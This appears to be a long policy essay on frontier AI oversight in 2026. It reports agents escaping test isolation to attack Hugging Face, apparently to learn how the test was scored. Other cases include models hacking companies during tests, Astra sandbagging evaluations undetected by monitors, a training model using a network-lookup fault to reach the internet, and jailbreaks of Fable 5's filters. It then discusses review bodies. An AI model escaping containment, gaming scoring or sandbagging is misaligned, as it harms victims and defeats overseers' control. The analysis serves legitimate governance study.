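In July 2026 OpenAI's models did serious harm before anyone had to decide whether to release them. The company was using ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and the outside world. METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

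Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the commentator thezvi, adds that OpenAI had trained models for months with access to a message board of this kind, and discovered it only after the break-in.

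OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. Outsiders have not confirmed this, but it is plausible, and it shows why reviewing only the decision to release a model is too narrow. Evaluators often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. The model may therefore be more dangerous during testing than it will ever be as a product, and advisers who first see it when the results arrive have missed that stage.

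OpenAI's rules had the same gap. They required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and as of July, OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical.

Other companies then found similar incidents in their own records. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each break-in happened in a single run, an inspector who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test because a faulty setup had given it internet access. On 18 September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google acknowledged that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

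California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. But OpenAI is not the only source for the central facts of the July attack, because the victim detected it and outside investigators examined the agents' records.

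### What OpenAI learned about Astra in four weeks

OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical classification for Astra, confirmed the classification 25 days later, and began releasing the model two days after that, on 3 September.

OpenAI learned most about what Astra could do. By September it had the results against the hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI also reports that, in tests on its new version of ExploitBench, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. These results justified replacing "cannot rule out" with a definite finding. They had less effect on how OpenAI treated the model, because it had already tightened its internal controls in August. The main advantage of a precautionary classification is that protection is already in place if the danger turns out to be real.

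OpenAI also tested Astra's safeguards against misuse with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but attackers can try more than once. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried ten jailbreaks would get past Astra's refusals at least once 59% of the time, and past Sol's almost always. They would still have to get past the separate filters that check requests and answers, and the monitoring of accounts. The real chance of success depends on how often all these layers fail together, which the refusal rate does not measure.

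OpenAI also released Astra knowing that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation when instructed to, without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid messages in innocent text, and it thought the danger might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

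OpenAI's case for release depended partly on monitors that stop an agent when it does something unauthorised. These monitors check actions as well as reasoning, so they are still useful if the written reasoning is misleading. But the company had found a weakness in one of its safeguards and released the model before fixing it. It regarded Astra's improved behaviour as the main protection.

OpenAI also used the four weeks to secure its own laboratories. It encrypted saved copies of its models, isolated them more strictly and required models to pass behavioural tests before staff could use them. It had stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

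OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" to allow release. In its announcement, the company did not say how much risk remained, who had advised it or whether anyone had disagreed. It did not publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so outsiders could not judge whether the advisers had favoured the release, accepted it reluctantly or asked for more time.

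The most informative outside evidence about Astra's behaviour appeared on 28 September, 25 days after the model went on the market, when AISI published its results from the simulated hacking contests. A limited release was still easier to defend than a full one, because OpenAI could tighten the limits. Four weeks was long enough to test Astra against known kinds of attack, but too short to learn much about unexpected ones.

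### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September

News outlets reported on the day of AISI's report that OpenAI was shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

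The public rarely learns anything about such advice. In this case it learned that researchers had objected, but not what they recommended or how bad the test results were. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had also gone beyond its instructions in AISI's simulations. GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse, or OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard after a new incident on 20 September. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without comparable results for both models. The difference matters because a stricter standard would have given OpenAI a reason to re-examine GPT-6 Astra.

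In the September incident, a research model in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to get round OpenAI's network barriers and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company had already rebuilt its defences in response to the Hugging Face attack and restarted its largest training run. It had sincerely tried to fix the problem, but its confidence in August was premature.

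OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. Under the proposal, developers would first formally consult advisers in the middle of development rather than at the end.

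### OpenAI's account of its reviews, and the outside assessors

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps models in sealed-off environments without live internet access. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their behaviour and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by the public.

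Once OpenAI staff can use a model, they may give it access to the internet, the company's messages and its code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring, as IT之家 explains. The company has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That would have helped in July only if someone had known there was something to stop, so the automatic checks may matter more. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI has described these measures, but outsiders have yet to report whether they work.

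On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements that will let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice if models undermined those controls.

Critics compared the agreements with a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme did not keep this promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal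 messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The assessors are limited in what they can publish as well as in what they can access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That right is valuable because readers who know that a company withheld evidence can at least treat the conclusions with more caution.

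Anthropic already gives evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls employee-like access inside the company. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

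### Anthropic's pause in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for new legislation and described three delays at Anthropic, at different stages of development. Some news reports wrongly treated these as a single six-week delay to the release of one model.

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **General release of new frontier models** | The filters that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Better filters |
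| **Full internal deployment of one frontier model** | Anthropic wanted to continue testing and strengthen its controls | Further tests and stronger monitoring |
| **The start of training for the next model** | Anthropic wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) | January 2027 at the earliest, after at least six weeks |

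Of the three, the pause on general release is the most relevant to this history. Amodei's reason, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), was that the misuse filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He did not claim that the models had caused harm. Like the classification of Opus 4, the pause puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model, but this time the safeguards were not ready and users had to wait.

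Amodei presented the training delay as a precaution too. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Outsiders cannot check either the rumours or Amodei's explanation.

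Alongside the delays, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Some campaigners thought these steps fell far short of what was needed. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day of the debut, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, a much stronger measure than a 14-day wait.

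Tech Trenches argued that the announcement served Anthropic's own interests. The company had just gone public, and its shares rose about 7% that morning. It had released updates to Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before the debut, so the delays had not stopped it from selling new products that autumn. Tech Trenches admitted that the share price is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. The timing does not prove a motive either, because a company that releases products every few weeks and is raising money will make almost any safety announcement close to a product release or a fundraising event.

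The author's objection about verification is harder to answer, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training begins. Anthropic alone decides when its filters and security are good enough, and which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

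Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October gives the company's account some independent support. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect the weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before the essay and had presented it to investors as a commercial risk.

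It is hard to judge how much Anthropic is giving up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is half of its lead. But a delay at the start of training affects sales only much later, and a company can recover some of the time if work done during the delay makes training go better. The pause on general release probably costs more per week, since it applies to models that already exist. Anthropic has published neither an estimate of that cost nor a test that the filters must pass before the pause ends.

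Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing such a test in advance and letting one of its embedded evaluators report the result. The public would then know if the company released the models without passing the test. At present, Anthropic can end the pause because the filters have improved, because a competitor has released something similar or because it needs the revenue, and its announcement might read the same in each case.

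OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman want shared standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before its model crossed an agreed threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI had found Astra weaker than its predecessor in this respect. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

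OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores as a first contribution, but calculated them on internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

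## Government officials and the release of models in 2026

Governments can ask to see evidence that companies won't publish, which could help officials check such claims. In June 2026 US officials began to influence releases directly. Within a month they had made Anthropic take two models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6. They had no published safety standard. Most of what the public knows about these interventions comes from an executive order, company statements, one official's testimony to Congress and letters that journalists obtained.

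### The order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary process for using it.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's cybersecurity capabilities. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

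Under the voluntary process, developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Several news reports instead described the period as a review before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the terms. The order doesn't specify what result should count against a release, or whether officials must report what they find. It also doesn't cover a model that is dangerous only in biology.

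The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the order otherwise hardly differs from a draft that leaked on 22 May. The shorter period matters most for tests with human participants. The laboratory trial with novices lasted eight weeks, so a similar trial with novice hackers could have fitted into 90 days but not into 30.

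The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or government approval before release. Officials kept their powers under other laws, however, and ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used one of them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had filters that blocked most requests about cybersecurity, while a small group of vetted defenders got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

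Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* reports that Anthropic said Fable 5 was safe for general use and that none of the hackers who tested its safeguards had got past them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The statement says Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

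On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its motive for going to the government remains unclear. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

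On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

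### Was the flaw serious?

Officials said that Anthropic would not withdraw the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

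Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaw was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later asked eight other models to produce the same exploit demonstration, and all eight did, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

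If eight weaker models can do the same thing, the demonstration is almost no evidence of how dangerous Fable 5 is. Anthropic ran the comparison and chose the expert, but outsiders could repeat the test if they had the report.

The finding is more informative about the safeguards. Officials were relying on filters to contain abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release, and within three days somebody had got past one. They had good reason to ask what else the filters would miss. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's method had got through only requests within that margin. This is plausible, but officials couldn't tell from one minor bypass how serious the next would be. They may have been right that Anthropic was too quick to dismiss the flaw, even if the flaw was minor, as Anthropic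 said.

The government's remedy did not fit the flaw well. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. The letter's terms would have barred a French hospital from using the model but let an American criminal keep using Amazon's method. The letter stopped misuse only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone.

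Officials also acted within a day of Amazon's first call. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision, since this kind of letter doesn't require it. The government had already tested Fable 5 before launch, but a day was very little time to find out whether other models could do the same.

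### What changed before the controls ended

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick then relaxed the controls in two steps.

| Decision | Known new evidence | Who is known to have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| **12 June:** suspend both models | Amazon's report of one bypass | Amazon, officials, Anthropic and an expert it consulted |
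| **26 June:** restore Mythos 5 to chosen US organisations | None beyond "significant progress" in the talks | Officials and Anthropic |
| **30 June:** withdraw all controls | A new filter and CAISI's tests of it | Officials and Anthropic, which published a summary |

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The letter did not address Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so officials first restored the version with fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the safety of Mythos 5 depends on who uses it, but Anthropic had limited that version to vetted users from the start. No public source explains what officials learned about those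 users in two weeks.

The decision of 30 June has a clearer basis. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also interrupted more harmless programming work. A new technique could have a very different success rate. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

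If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, that view is hard to reconcile with the suspension. Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses these risks, and its researchers apparently thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had found inadequate. Perhaps nobody asked them before 12 June, or perhaps they judged the safeguards as a whole while officials worried about one weakness. Only CAISI's own report could settle this, and the public has only Anthropic's description.

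Lutnick also cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, in a public post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter to Anthropic also relied on the company's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

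Such promises may lead to earlier warnings about the next flaw, but they are not evidence that a model is safe. Lutnick did not always distinguish promises from evidence of safety. In September he told an interviewer that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked", as Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported.

The suspension lasted 18 days and led to a better filter and another round of government tests. But officials never said publicly what they needed to learn or what would satisfy them. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether they lifted the controls because the risk had fallen, Anthropic had become more cooperative or the shutdown was costing too much.

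Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need a common way to rate jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have let both sides say exactly where they disagreed on 12 June. Officials would still have had to decide what score warranted action, and the companies writing the scale will themselves be affected by the scores.

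### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the limit applied to all three versions, named Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said only Sol advanced the frontier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Officials gave no public reason for restricting the two weaker versions, though they may have had one.

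OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and said, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology. Officials approved customers case by case, and the eligibility criteria were unclear. They reportedly hoped that the delay would let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

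On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that CAISI had done further testing and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

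The denial is accurate about the June order, which doesn't require anyone to ask permission. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's newest models off the market. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. An administration official had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler testified in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path. Developers have to take such remarks seriously, whatever the order says about licences.

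Critics objected that nobody knew what a company had to do to pass. *What Should Be Done*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in June that the administration itself did not know, and predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request for a public release until they had a standard. Contrary to that prediction, officials soon allowed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The criticism still applies, because they gave approval without publishing the standard they had lacked when they earlier refused it. On the day GPT-5.6 went public, TechCrunch published an article on the lack of transparency in these decisions, according to *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

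Members of Congress complained too. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said at Kessler's hearing the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

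The June decisions came before the agencies' 1 August deadline for producing the benchmark and the framework, and OpenAI pointed out that both sides were working before the standards existed. Lack of time can explain why officials had no finished standard in June, but not why they published no reasons afterwards.

### From Astra to the Super Intelligence Force

Astra was the first major test of the voluntary approach after that deadline. Sam Altman called the government's review of the model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published what the reviewers tested, whether they used the classified benchmark or what they concluded. OpenAI had just classified Astra as Critical, so a second opinion on its safeguards would have been more useful to the public than one on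 any earlier model's.

The administration's next steps gave the companies more of the work. On 29 September, six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the Federal Trade Commission's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton*).

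The Force has 120 days to write a report, due in February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." Trump gave the Force the job of keeping America ahead in AI as well as studying the dangers. Britain's agriculture ministry had a similar double duty to farmers and consumers during the BSE crisis, and its advisers found the ministry too optimistic.

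In October the Force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Outside testers badly need such reports. Companies had found several of the summer's break-ins only by searching their own records, so a duty to report incidents is useful mainly if companies must also search for them.

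Meanwhile the government's technical testers became weaker. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, but testers who report to the people negotiating with a company will find it harder to challenge a deal those people have made.

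On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies and set dates for carrying out the accord. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that a committee of each company's board will "aim" to review compliance by that January date. The companies choose the auditors and write the standards. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the results.

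### What official clearance means

Britain more clearly separates testing a model from permitting its release. When the British government set up AISI in 2023, it said the institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for a developer's decision to release one. AISI publishes what it tested and under what conditions. For instance, it disclosed the setup error in its report on the Zero Energy range.

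This approach has drawbacks. AISI cannot stop a release, and it published its most worrying results on Astra only after the model went on sale. It also cannot control how others use its name. Anthropic listed AISI among Fable 5's testers when it defended the model in June, and many readers would take that as an endorsement. Readers can still compare such a claim with what AISI has written about its role.

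US officials have mostly avoided calling a model safe. Lutnick's letter of 26 June covered a few trusted users, and the White House denied having approved GPT-5.6 at all. Neither statement literally promises the public much, but when officials hold a model back because of a danger, test it in private and then allow its release, people reasonably infer that the danger has passed.

That inference needs evidence that officials would have stopped a dangerous model. In every case that became public in 2026, the model they had reviewed or restricted eventually went on sale. Suppose officials would clear all harmless models and 95% of hazardous ones. If one model in ten is hazardous, a clearance lowers the probability of a hazard only from 10% to 9.5%. The true figures are unknown, but the government could show that its reviews are stricter by publishing a refusal or the conditions it imposed. A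 review can also help even if officials refuse nothing, as when one led Anthropic to improve a filter. In that case, the improvement is the reason for confidence, so the public needs to know what it was.

Clearance can also cover fewer dangers than people assume. The disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were mainly about outsiders misusing a model for cyberattacks. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Claude models show that a model can pass a review of one danger while another goes unexamined. They don't show that officials were wrong about the products they had examined, because they happened during the companies' own tests.

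The White House's denial also leaves responsibility unclear. If a cleared model causes harm, the developer can say the government tested it, and officials can say they never gave permission. Customers may therefore rely on a judgement that neither has agreed to defend. An adviser who hears that officials raised no objection should ask which dangers they examined, which version and safeguards they tested, and whether they will confirm their answers in writing.

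In December, after the meeting on the accord, the White House said that members of the Force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statement would still be true if the discoveries endangered a few important systems now, or most systems in two years. The government does not appear to have published the assessment, and the companies that repeated it include developers with a commercial interest in avoiding alarm. The assessment may well be correct, but the statement does not specify which systems are at risk or by when, and a bank needs to know both to decide how quickly to replace its encryption.

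## Designing the body and writing its advice

The government's assessment of the cryptography discoveries would be more useful to a bank if the bank knew who wrote it, whether anyone disagreed and what would change its conclusions. Whoever sets up an advisory body settles most of this before there is a model to assess, by choosing who appoints the members, who drafts the papers and who may publish them.

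### Who holds which power

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leaders appoint the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group, and members serve for one year. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can then recommend release, more tests or different conditions. A chief executive who disliked the advice could reject it and choose different members the next year. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but its directors need to know about an issue before they can ask about it.

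Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still decide, and the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause development over inadequate safeguards. Anthropic created a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect some of the company's directors.

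The European Union's AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the European Commission selects. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand information, test the model and, if necessary, restrict or recall it, but an alert does not oblige it to act. The panel's right to raise a concern unasked is valuable because most advisory bodies wait for a developer or an official to consult them.

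Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments license private organisations to regulate AI developers. Anthropic's draft rules of June 2026 include a version of this idea. According to The Decoder, each developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluators.

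| | Who appoints | Who drafts | Who decides | Who can veto | What the public sees | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group** | Company leaders | Staff, then the group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, with its safety committee overseeing | Test results and reasons, sometimes redacted | A model or change that might cross a threshold |
| **Anthropic's scaling policy** | The company | Company staff | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Nobody outside the company | Risk reports and some outside reviews | The calendar |
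| **EU scientific panel** | European Commission | Members, with the AI Office as secretariat | European Commission | The Commission, not the panel | Members' declared interests | Suspicion of a concrete risk |
| **UK's AISI** | British government | Its own staff | The developer | Nobody | Selected results and test conditions | Usually an agreement with the developer |
| **US testing centre (CAISSI)** | Commerce Department | Its own staff | The developer | The department, through export controls | Little by late 2026 | A developer's request or officials' concern |
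| **Licensed private verifiers (proposed)** | A government agency licenses them | The verifier | The agency | The agency | Risk reports and serious incidents | Training, internal use or release |

None of the existing bodies gives its experts a veto.

### Separating safety from promotion

After the BSE crisis, Britain moved responsibility for food safety from the agriculture ministry to a new Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000. The law that created the agency lets it publish the advice it gives ministers. In 1975, the United States had similarly split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

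Governments have mostly not separated the job of promoting AI from the job of overseeing it. AISI belongs to a British department that also seeks AI investment. The EU's AI Office runs programmes to spread the use of AI, enforces the AI Act and serves as the scientific panel's secretariat. The American testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. A company cannot fully separate the two jobs, but its safety group could report to the board instead of the executives who launch the products.

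The case against separation is that a body responsible only for safety has little reason to care about the benefits of release. Critics of America's nuclear regulator complained about this for decades, and in 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. A separate body may still depend on the industry. Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996, yet the agency later let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

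Keeping whoever estimates the risk separate is still worthwhile, because plenty of other people will argue for the benefits. The advisers should report the harm that withholding a model might do, but nobody should judge them by how well the industry performs. They also need enough technical staff of their own, or they will depend on the developer as the aviation agency depended on Boeing.

### A secretariat that chooses its own papers

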